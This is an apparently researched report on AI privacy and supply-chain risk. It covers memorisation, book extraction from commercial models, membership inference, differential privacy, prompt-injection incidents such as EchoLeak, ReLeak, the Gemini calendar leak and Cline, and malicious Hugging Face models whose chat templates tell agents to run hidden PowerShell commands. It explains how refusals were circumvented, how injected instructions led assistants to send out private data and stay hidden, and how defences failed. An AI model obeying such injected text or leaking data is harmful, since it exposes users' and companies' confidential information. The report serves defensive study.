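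### Why models memorise

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training process adjusts its weights to make the correct token more probable. For most text, the model improves by learning general patterns such as grammar. But no general pattern predicts the last four digits of somebody's phone number, so the model can get them right only by storing them.

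A model is more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in its training data, because each appearance pushes the weights towards the same continuation. Developers add to the repetition when they train on a dataset several times to get more out of it. Past a certain number of repeats, models tend to memorise the data and become worse at handling new text, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026). *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that models can also piece a passage together from several overlapping or similar versions. If fifty websites print a press release with small changes, the model may learn it almost as if it had read the same text fifty times.

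Larger models usually memorise more. Nasr and colleagues found that memorised passages made up 0.29% of the output of the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and 0.79% of the output of the version with 65 billion. The effect may level off within some model families. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, memorised less than the others, but those with 4, 12 and 27 billion differed little.

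The length of the prompt affects how much training data an attacker can recover, though not how much the model has stored. Thousands of documents may contain the words "please contact", but perhaps only one contains the whole paragraph before a particular phone number. An attacker who already has that paragraph can get the model to produce the number more easily.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. It also warns that a failed attempt to recover a passage does not prove that the model hasn't memorised it. For example, a model that gives each correct token of a memorised 50-token passage a probability of 99% has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of reproducing the whole passage, so nearly two attempts in five would fail.

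### Whole books from commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts in August and September 2025 to recover 13 older books from four commercial models. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it did so accurately, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had tried many altered versions of the request.

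The researchers scored the results by near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = words in matching passages ÷ words in the whole book

A passage counted only if at least 100 of its words matched the book in the same order, with small gaps allowed. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Altered requests needed | Cost of the continuation |
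|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by safety. The 4% recovered from GPT-4.1 still amounts to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting training data for all four models, and none of the models could continue its opening.

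Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised, yet most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The results therefore show what is possible with famous books, which probably appear many times in training data. The companies have since released newer models. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, measured 200 books in a range of open models and found that the amount memorised varied enormously by book and model. An average rate for a whole training set is therefore little help to an individual book's author.

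Customers can also weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* (Tishler, 2026) describes a preprint in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 were fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not among the examples. IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence* reports that fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by unrelated authors, whereas fine-tuning on artificial stories led them to reproduce almost none. The models had apparently memorised the books during their original training. A company that sells fine-tuning should therefore test for memorisation both before and after fine-tuning.

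### Four things an attacker might learn

Recovering a passage of text is the most obvious leak, but an attacker can also learn about the training data from a model that has never repeated a sentence of it.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The exact or nearly exact text of a training example | A customer's email signature |
| Membership inference | Whether a record the attacker already has was in the training set | That a named person's file was among an HIV clinic's records |
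| Model inversion | What a typical input for some category looks like | A blurred but recognisable face for one name in a face-recognition system |
| Property inference | A fact about the dataset as a whole | The share of a lender's customers who missed a payment |

In model inversion, the attacker can start with a random image and keep changing it until the model is confident that it shows a particular person. The result may not match any single photograph in the training set. The attack reveals most when every example in a category shows the same person. A category such as "husky" covers many different dogs, so the attacker gets a picture of a generic dog.

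Property inference may harm no individual in the dataset but still give a competitor useful information about the business. A defence that protects each person's record may do nothing to stop it.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Membership inference relies on models often predicting text they trained on better than similar text they didn't. A simple test scores how well the model predicts a record and classifies the record as training data if the score is high enough. But a model also predicts common phrases well, so the stronger tests compare its score with those of reference models that the attacker trained with and without the record.

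Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were patients at an HIV clinic that trained a model on its records. A person's presence in the training set reveals their diagnosis. The attacker can choose between two tests for whether someone was in the training set.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged (true-positive rate) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Non-members flagged (false-positive rate) | 1,980 of 9,900 (20%) | About 1 of 9,900 (0.01%) |
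| Accuracy, averaged over the two groups | 70% | 52.5% |
| Chance that a flagged person was a patient | 60 ÷ 2,040 = 3% | 5 ÷ 6 = 83% |

A blackmailer could do little with test A's list, because 97% of the people on it were never patients. Test B identifies five patients with only about one mistake, even though its average accuracy is barely better than chance. An analyst should therefore measure how many members a test catches when it wrongly flags very few non-members, such as one in 10,000.

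Researchers doubt that membership inference tests work well on large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) note that weaker tests have proved brittle, succeeding almost arbitrarily. They applied one of the strongest tests to models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and trained reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. The test worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the test gives a random member of the training set a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Like average accuracy, AUC can be low even when the test identifies a few members with confidence. An outsider would also find it very expensive to train reference models comparable to today's leading systems.

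The choice of examples can make a test look better than it is. If all the known non-members are articles written after the model's training ended, a test might separate them from the members by the events they mention, without using any information from the model. Researchers are openly sceptical of such attacks on language models. *G-Drift MIA* (2026), which proposes a newer test, cites a paper that describes them as "Rushing Nowhere" in its title.

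Extraction can provide much stronger evidence of membership. If a model produces a long, distinctive passage from a book, as models did in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, by far the most likely explanation is that the passage was in its training data.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Mauri and Damiani's definition of confidentiality required that an observer learn no more about a record from the model than from one trained without it. Differential privacy relaxes this by allowing a small difference and putting a limit on it. Let *D* be a training set and *D′* the same set with one record added or removed. Let *M* be the training method, which involves some randomness, and *S* any set of models that it might produce. The method is differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D′* and *S*,

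Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e^ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

*ε* (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and *δ* (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions to that limit. The table omits *δ* and shows the most an attacker could learn from the model about whether someone's record was in the training set.

| *ε* | *e^ε* | A belief of 50% rises to at most | A belief of 1% rises to at most | Most members caught at a false-positive rate of 0.01% |
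|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 6.9% | 0.074% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% | 30% |

Test B catches 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which is impossible at *ε* = 2 because the formula allows it only if *ε* is above about 6.2. At *ε* = 8 the guarantee is weak, though a real attack may achieve much less than the formula allows.

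The guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker already knows or which attack they use. But it covers one record, and a person may have many. If ten records describe the same patient, the limit for that patient becomes 10*ε*, so a method with *ε* = 1 allows a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. A buyer therefore needs to know what the seller counts as one record, as well as the value of *ε*. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on checking such claims.

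Differential privacy also does not hide anything the model would have learned without a given person's record. If a model learns from thousands of records that smoking causes cancer, someone can use it to infer that a particular smoker is at risk, whether or not that smoker's record was in the data. For the same reason, differential privacy does not prevent property inference.

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is to cap how far each example can change the weights at every step and then add random noise. This makes the model less accurate and usually requires more computing power. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) presented what was then the largest open-weight language model trained this way from the start. Google's tests detected no memorisation in it, but it was less useful than comparable models trained without the guarantee. The model may also fail to learn public facts that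 appear in only a few documents, because the cap limits their influence along with that of private details. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) links such training to hallucination, the production of false statements.

### Less expensive defences

Most developers rely on simpler measures, which carry no comparable guarantee.

| Defence | What it does | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
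|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Limits the influence of each record | Patterns shared by many records; details repeated across one person's records | A less useful model, more computing |
| Removing duplicates | Reduces repetition | Near-copies; text memorised from few appearances | Processing the dataset |
| Filtering outputs | Blocks answers that match protected text | Near-copies; everything still stored in the weights | Some legitimate quotations |
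| Leaving sensitive data out | Gives the model nothing to memorise | Anything the screening misses | Whatever the model could have learned from the data |

Coarse removal of duplicates from training data did little to reduce memorisation in tests by Nasr and colleagues. They compared two versions of Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion weights. They estimated that the version trained on data without duplicates had about 5% fewer recoverable sequences, but memorised text made up 0.58% of its output, compared with 0.45% for the other version. They could not explain the increase. Removing duplicates should help a great deal if repetition is a main cause of memorisation, but the developers' method was too coarse and probably left many repeated passages inside documents that differed elsewhere.

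An output filter that looks only for exact matches would miss most of the memorised text the Gemma 3 models produced, because about 24 times as much of it was approximately memorised as exactly memorised. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) raises the same objection. A filter that blocks only training text can also help an attacker with membership inference, because a refusal confirms that the text was in the training data. Filters give no protection once a thief has the weights and runs the model unfiltered.

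Leaving sensitive data out of training protects that data against all four attacks, but the developer has to recognise it first. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) showed that when screening is imperfect, an attacker with only black-box access can efficiently exploit what the model has memorised. The paper also argues that differential privacy can be wasteful for text, because it protects every sentence of an email equally although most contain nothing confidential. It proposes combining screening with differentially private training. Leaving out all patient data would defeat the purpose of a hospital's model, so that data needs some protection during training.

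### Could the attacker get it more cheaply elsewhere?

Nasr and colleagues could confirm that a passage was memorised only by finding it in public text, so an attacker could have downloaded the same passages for free. Similarly, people can read *Harry Potter* without spending $120 to extract it from Claude. For a developer, the greater risk from memorised books is a lawsuit. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, which makes the price and difficulty of extraction important evidence.

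*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for memorization in models trained on patient records without names. The more an attacker already knew about a patient, the more likely the model was to leak something further, according to MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*. But Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, sees little risk if the attacker must first know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests, because someone with that much access has little need to attack the model. Patients with unusual conditions are more exposed because a few details may be enough to identify them. The harm also depends on what leaks, since revealing an HIV diagnosis can be far more damaging than revealing a patient's age.

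An attacker might also find it easier to steal the original records than to extract them from the model. MIT News reports that US authorities recorded 747 breaches of health information in 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people, and that most involved hacking or other IT incidents. If a hospital's database is poorly protected, securing it may protect patients' data better than retraining the model.

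If a company trains a model on its own support emails and sells access to it, the model may be the cheapest way to obtain those emails. They are not on the web, and the company may guard the original database well, but a customer can query the model for a fraction of a cent. Before training, the company should consider whether it needs the emails at all and test, perhaps on a small trial model, how little a customer would need to know to recover something damaging.

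## Private data leaked by an AI assistant

An AI assistant can leak documents that were never in its training data, because it reads them while it works. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider take such documents by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, so researchers call it a "zero-click" flaw. Microsoft fixed it in 2025 and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. In 2026, attackers took private data from AI companies, mostly by more ordinary means.

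### How an email could carry data out

Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. It first searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and chats, then puts the most relevant passages into a prompt for a language model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Copilot can read only what the employee can read, and outsiders can't query it. But anyone can email the employee, and Copilot searches those emails too.

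The attacker's email contained instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a routine question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with private documents. The model would then follow the instructions and write confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser would contact that address automatically, as it does to load a picture, sending the details to the attacker.

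The data had to get past several defences on the way, which Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace one by one.

| Trust boundary | Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sender to the prompt | A classifier that looks for hostile instructions | The email read like a normal request to a colleague |
| Outside email to private documents | No effective separation inside the prompt | The model could apply instructions from one passage to all the others |
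| Model to the displayed answer | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter missed some ways of writing a link |
| Browser to the internet | A list of approved sites | A Microsoft service on the list would pass requests on to other sites |

The link filter and the approved list failed through ordinary web-security faults, and fixing either one could have stopped the zero-click version of the attack. Only the failures inside the prompt were specific to language models. The email also contained an instruction telling Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

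### Severity and repair

Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of security flaws. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

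Microsoft was well placed to check, because the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services. Customers would have found it much harder, because the theft looked like Copilot's normal work. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Customers could still have limited the damage by restricting what each employee, and therefore Copilot, could read.

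Sources disagree about the flaw's severity on the standard scale from 0 to 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 9.3 (critical), while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* gives 7.5 (high). The lower score applies if the damage stays within the flawed component. If an analyst decides that the flaw in Copilot exposes data that other systems are supposed to protect, the same formula gives 8.6. A score of 9.3 requires a further assumption, such as that an attacker can also alter data to a limited extent. The score therefore depends partly on where the analyst draws a trust boundary. It also doesn't measure how likely an attack is, so a firm can't use it as the probability when calculating expected loss.

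### The confused deputy

EchoLeak is a recent case of the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider misleads a program into using its own privileges on the outsider's behalf. Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to files in a protected directory, where the company also kept its billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save some of its output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

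Ravia makes a similar comparison, to Unix programs that run with their owner's privileges no matter who starts them. Copilot had the employee's right to read private files. The sender of the email didn't have that right, but got Copilot to use it for them.

Hardy's remedy tied each permission to the request it was meant for, so the compiler would open the user's file with the user's permission. This works because a compiler receives the file name separately from its own instructions, and a programmer can write code that checks whose permission applies. A language model's prompt has no such separation, so a programmer can't add the same check there.

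Inspecting the text is a poor substitute for that separation, because the wording may not reveal who wrote it. A request to gather a project's confidential files may be harmless in a manager's email but hostile in a stranger's.

### Filtering text or limiting the assistant

In a blog post, Willison (2025) gives three conditions that together make such leaks possible, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. A filter is meant to keep hostile text away from the model. A restrictive design is based on the assumption that some will get through, so it removes one of the other two conditions or prevents all three from occurring in the same task.

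According to Ravia, filters like Microsoft's classifier are hard to train because good collections of real attacks are scarce and an attack can take almost any topic, tone or language. An attacker can also keep rewriting an email until it passes, so a filter that stops 99% of known attacks may stop none of the attacks from someone willing to experiment.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. A buyer should therefore ask whether a filter's testers knew how it worked and had time to change their approach.

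Copilot itself provided further evidence in 2026. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three more zero-click flaws in it. They came from the same research team, which now belongs to Cato Networks. The team used AI agents to write and test hostile prompts, and Microsoft's classifier again failed to stop the attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists the ways out:

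- Bing, Microsoft's search service, fetched an image whose address contained the data. Microsoft repaired this on 15 November.
- Microsoft's background systems opened web addresses in documents that Copilot had written. Microsoft repaired this on 11 November.
- Code that Copilot ran got around the limits on its access to the internet. Microsoft repaired this on 17 September and rated it 8.6.

Cato knew of no affected customers. It complained that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems and so has an interest in saying this, but three working attacks are good evidence that the underlying weakness remained.

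Blocking known routes for data leaks is useful, but it is easy to miss one. Google's assistant, Gemini, had a flaw that leaked data through a calendar. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers the attack, which researchers at Miggo Security described. It used a meeting invitation with hidden instructions. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised their private meetings in a new calendar event, which the attacker could read under many companies' settings. Google has since fixed the flaw. A threat model for an assistant should therefore list every place where the assistant can write something that an outsider might read, including calendars, shared files and error reports.

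Each restriction also takes something away from the user.

| Restriction | Effect on an attacker | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore email from outside the company | Email no longer brings in hostile text | Help with messages from customers and suppliers |
| Remove outside links and images from answers | The EchoLeak exit closes, but others may remain | Links to useful sources |
| Ask the user before sending or sharing anything | The user can refuse | Time, and people may approve requests without reading them |
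| Withhold private files from any task that involves outside text | The assistant has much less to steal | Tasks that need both, such as checking a supplier's invoice against a contract |

Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot in some situations. They acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information, but they don't measure how much less useful this makes it. They also suggest marking outside text with tags and instructing the model not to follow any commands between them. This takes little effort, but it works only if the model follows the instruction, and a carefully worded email might cause it not to.

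Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues measured the drawbacks of a stricter design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads emails and documents and extracts the details the program needs, but it can't send anything or use other tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before letting any data out.

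Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Maria the report she requested. A hostile email might trick the reading model into choosing the wrong file, but the email couldn't add a step to the program. The software could also refuse to send Maria a file she has no right to see, so the separation no longer depends on the model's judgement.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs such as handling email and making payments, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The restrictions thus reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth. That loss seems acceptable for an assistant with access to confidential files, though it may be larger in a real office. CaMeL is less suited to open-ended requests such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", because the assistant can't plan the work until it has read the emails. Someone also has to write the rules, and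 the design can't stop a dishonest email from making a summary false.

### Deliberate attacks in 2026

Researchers found EchoLeak, ReLeak and the Gemini flaw. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals have been developing their own tools to inject prompts into AI agents. Confirmed thefts of private data through prompt injection are harder to find.

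The closest case involves Cline, a company that makes an AI coding assistant. In December 2025 it set up Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and allowed it to run commands. Anyone could give Claude instructions by filing a report. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands on the machine. From there an attacker could reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its software.

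The researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. It then removed the automated sorting within 30 minutes, but while hurrying to replace its credentials, it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed another AI agent on users' computers. Cline withdrew it after about eight hours. Rizwan says that the added agent was legitimate software and that nobody took user data.

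Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had found. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence that the credential was misused. Cline's account shows how prompt injection could have exposed the credential, but not how the person who misused it got it. A headline from the security firm Socket, listed in the AI Incident Database, calls the route "suspected".

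The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December a developer's AI agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool when it received error messages telling it to send back the user's login name, the computer's IP address, the agent's task and its operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud admitted sending the prompts, called them a security measure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop. The developer did not supply the information, and there is no evidence that any agent complied.

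The developer had checked the servers' security certificate and confirmed that the messages came from Alibaba Cloud. A certificate proves who sent a message, but an assistant also needs a rule about what that sender may ask it to do. A company that trusts its suppliers' systems could easily leave this rule out of its threat model.

### Leaks from ordinary faults

Fireworks AI runs language models for other companies, including the maker of Notion, a note-taking app. In November 2026 an attacker misused Fireworks' internal credentials to obtain conversations between Notion customers and the app's AI features. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* says the breach affected less than 1% of workspaces and Notion's own systems remained secure. Most records had no names attached, but they contained everything users had typed, which could include passwords.

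Copies of the conversations were already on a supplier's systems, so the attacker did not need prompt injection. Fireworks at first believed that the attacker had reached only artificial test data. It told its partners about the breach on 2 November and warned on 6 November that real customer records might be involved. Notion confirmed the full list on 8 November. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports that the attacker also took payment information and some datasets, and that Fireworks had suffered another leak in October.

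A misconfigured service can be even easier to exploit. Chainstack, a blockchain company, had left a monitoring tool open to the internet with its default administrator password. In late October an attacker got in through the tool, found credentials for the main systems, and exposed customers' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords, according to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026). The attacker used an AI agent, but a person could have exploited the same mistake.

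An assistant can also leak data without any attacker. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* reports that Copilot once summarised emails marked confidential despite a policy that should have prevented it. Microsoft has fixed that fault, but many companies give employees access to far more files than they need. Few people would search thousands of folders to find a redundancy plan, but an assistant may find it while answering a simple question.

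Nobody seems to have counted losses from prompt injection and from ordinary faults on the same basis. In the cases described here, ordinary faults account for nearly all confirmed losses of private data. Fireworks and Chainstack lost customers' data, while no customer is known to have lost any through EchoLeak or ReLeak. This fits the low count for prompt injection in OWASP's incident records.

Incident classifications can obscure how data leaked. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the leak of 1.5 million access tokens from Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, among its examples of "prompt leaks". Wiz, the security firm that investigated Moltbook, traced the exposure to a misconfigured database. A reader who relied on the paper's label might spend money on prompt filters when the platform needed better access controls on its database.

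Like OWASP's count, however, the comparison probably misses some prompt injection attacks, because an assistant that leaks a file has permission to read it, whereas database theft often leaves records of an unusual login. The possible damage also differs. EchoLeak exposed every Copilot customer at once, though a single repair protected them all. Default passwords and careless suppliers endanger fewer people at a time, but each company has to find these weaknesses itself.

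Decoys can make leaks easier to detect. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security firm Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing unique web addresses and fake credentials that nobody had a legitimate reason to use. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that strangers visited the addresses and tried the credentials. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attackers stealing prompts from three companies that host models. A firm could put similar decoys among its own emails and files, so that anyone who used one would reveal a leak, whether it came from an assistant or a database.

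## Malicious code in downloaded models and packages

A developer who downloads a model or a software package may run a stranger's code on a machine that holds passwords, customer data or the firm's own weights. Any company that uses other people's software faces this risk, but trained models give attackers a new kind of file to hide malicious code in, and sometimes a new way to get someone to run it. A model that carries such code may still work normally. Harmful behaviour learned from training data is a separate problem, which a search for hostile code would not find.

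### Five models on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that five were malicious and had 2,428 downloads by the next day. All five came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, and offered "uncensored" models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests.

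The models were stored in GGUF, a popular file format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file starts with a header and some settings, followed by a list of where each block of weights begins and ends, and then the weights. Programs that run the model read only the parts that the header points to and ignore anything after the final block.

Mir2k put a Windows trojan, a hostile program hidden inside something useful, in that ignored space. The model loaded and answered normally because nothing read the extra data. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the trojan's size as 11.47 megabytes, whereas a model with nine billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight.

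The trojan was in a part of the model file that nothing reads, so it couldn't start by itself. To get it to run, Mir2k also used the chat template, a small program in the file's settings that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. A template can add text that never appears in the chat window, and this one added an instruction to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows tool for controlling the computer with typed commands. A user who copied and ran the command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

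The timdedid models contained no trojan, but their template added a false instruction when the user's message included the words "What is". The instruction told any AI agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it out of sight. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models | 2 | 3 |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
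| Contents besides the model | A trojan and, later, a hostile template | A hostile template |
| What still had to happen | The user ran the command that the model printed | The model obeyed, and the agent had permission to run commands |
| Possible damage | Theft of passwords, spying through the screen and webcam, cryptocurrency mining | Unknown |

The download figures for each account come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Düzgün uses "victims" in the headline but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected.

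The trojan is an ordinary attack delivered in a new way, and a hand-written program could have carried it just as well. The timdedid attack depends on a model that follows instructions, so it is a form of prompt injection. The hostile text arrives inside the model file, so a filter that checks only incoming emails and documents would not detect it.

### When the files appeared and disappeared

Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, and Faisal both date the Mir2k uploads to 22 and 24 November. ThreatRoundup also says the account created its repositories on 22 November. HeadTopics' Japanese report, *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, dates the first model to 14 November and the second to 16 November. The later dates are probably right, since three reports of the same research support them. A firm that searches for infected files by their hashes doesn't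 need to know which dates are correct.

The reports also differ on points that matter more to anyone who downloaded the models. According to HeadTopics, the malware would run once an application loaded the new template, but Cornelißen explains that someone still had to run the command. The early files already contained the trojan, and Mir2k added the trigger on 26 November, but a Hong Kong report, 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, describes those files as completely clean. Someone who downloaded a model on 23 November and relied on that report would have left the trojan on their disk.

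All five models were still online on 27 November. Faisal reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them and that downloads had reached 2,807. The Hong Kong report dates the removal to 29 November, which seems a day late. Cornelißen checked on the 29th and confirmed that all five were gone.

A copy of one timdedid model was still available that day in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models. The copy had 173 downloads. Cornelißen identified it without downloading it, because its published hash matched that of the malicious file.

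### What the count leaves out

Five repositories out of 3,273,389 is about 0.00015%, or one in 655,000. But according to Faisal, only 226,310 of those repositories contained GGUF files, which raises the share to 0.0022%, or one in 45,000.

People don't choose repositories at random, so neither figure is the chance that a user will download malware. Someone who searches for uncensored models for security work is much more likely to find one of these five than someone who follows a link from a well-known developer's website.

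The November scan covered only what was online on one day, so it missed malicious models that had already been removed. One was a fake version of OpenAI's free Privacy Filter model, which an account called Open-OSS published in May and Hugging Face removed long before the scan. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the account copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) puts the repository's downloads at about 244,000 within 18 hours, or 100 times as many as Düzgün counted for all five models. The attackers probably inflated that number to make the repository look trustworthy.

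Düzgün scanned model repositories, but Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, pages where people run demonstrations in a browser. The security firm JFrog found at least 3,501 Spaces that led visitors towards malware disguised as computer-game cheats, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Most of that activity was on 29 and 30 November, after Düzgün's scan. The attackers seem to expect each batch of pages to last only a couple of days, so a scan on any one date would miss most of them.

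The Next Web (2026) reports that the security firm Protect AI, using a broader definition, found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of the more than four million models it examined. The flagged models are about 1.3% of the total, more than 8,000 times Düzgün's share. Many of the suspicious files may be harmless, because a file can contain code without doing any damage. Düzgün's five are confirmed attacks, but that research covered only particular tricks in one format. A firm that wants a probability for its own expected-loss calculation would learn more from checking which models its staff download and how they load them than from either count.

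### How a model file can run code

Python programs often save data in a format called pickle. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, has long used it for weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include calls to Python functions. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs a command as soon as someone loads it.

halaali198 (2026), in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, found such a file in March. It gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it, and it had 108 downloads in three days. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes, enough for about 5,000 weights at two bytes each, whereas even the smallest Qwen2 model has about half a billion. A user who looked at the file size would have known that it wasn't a language model. None of the scanners on Hugging Face had flagged it, though some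 had yet to finish.

**Custom loading code.** A model with an unusual design may need code that the standard software lacks, so its publisher can supply Python files that build it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library, runs these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. With the setting on, loading the model runs the publisher's code, which can do anything the user can do. The fake Privacy Filter used a cruder method and came with instructions to run a script.

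Most software runs a chat template in a restricted environment where it can rearrange text but can't control the computer. JFrog knows of only one publicly reported case in which loading a GGUF file let its template run harmful code, which affected versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72. Both accounts in Düzgün's scan got around the restriction by using the template to write text and leaving a person or an agent to run the command. Pillar Security had described poisoned templates in July 2025, and Düzgün cites a later laboratory study that tested them on 18 models. The November models seem to be the first found in real attacks.

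### Models published by an AI agent

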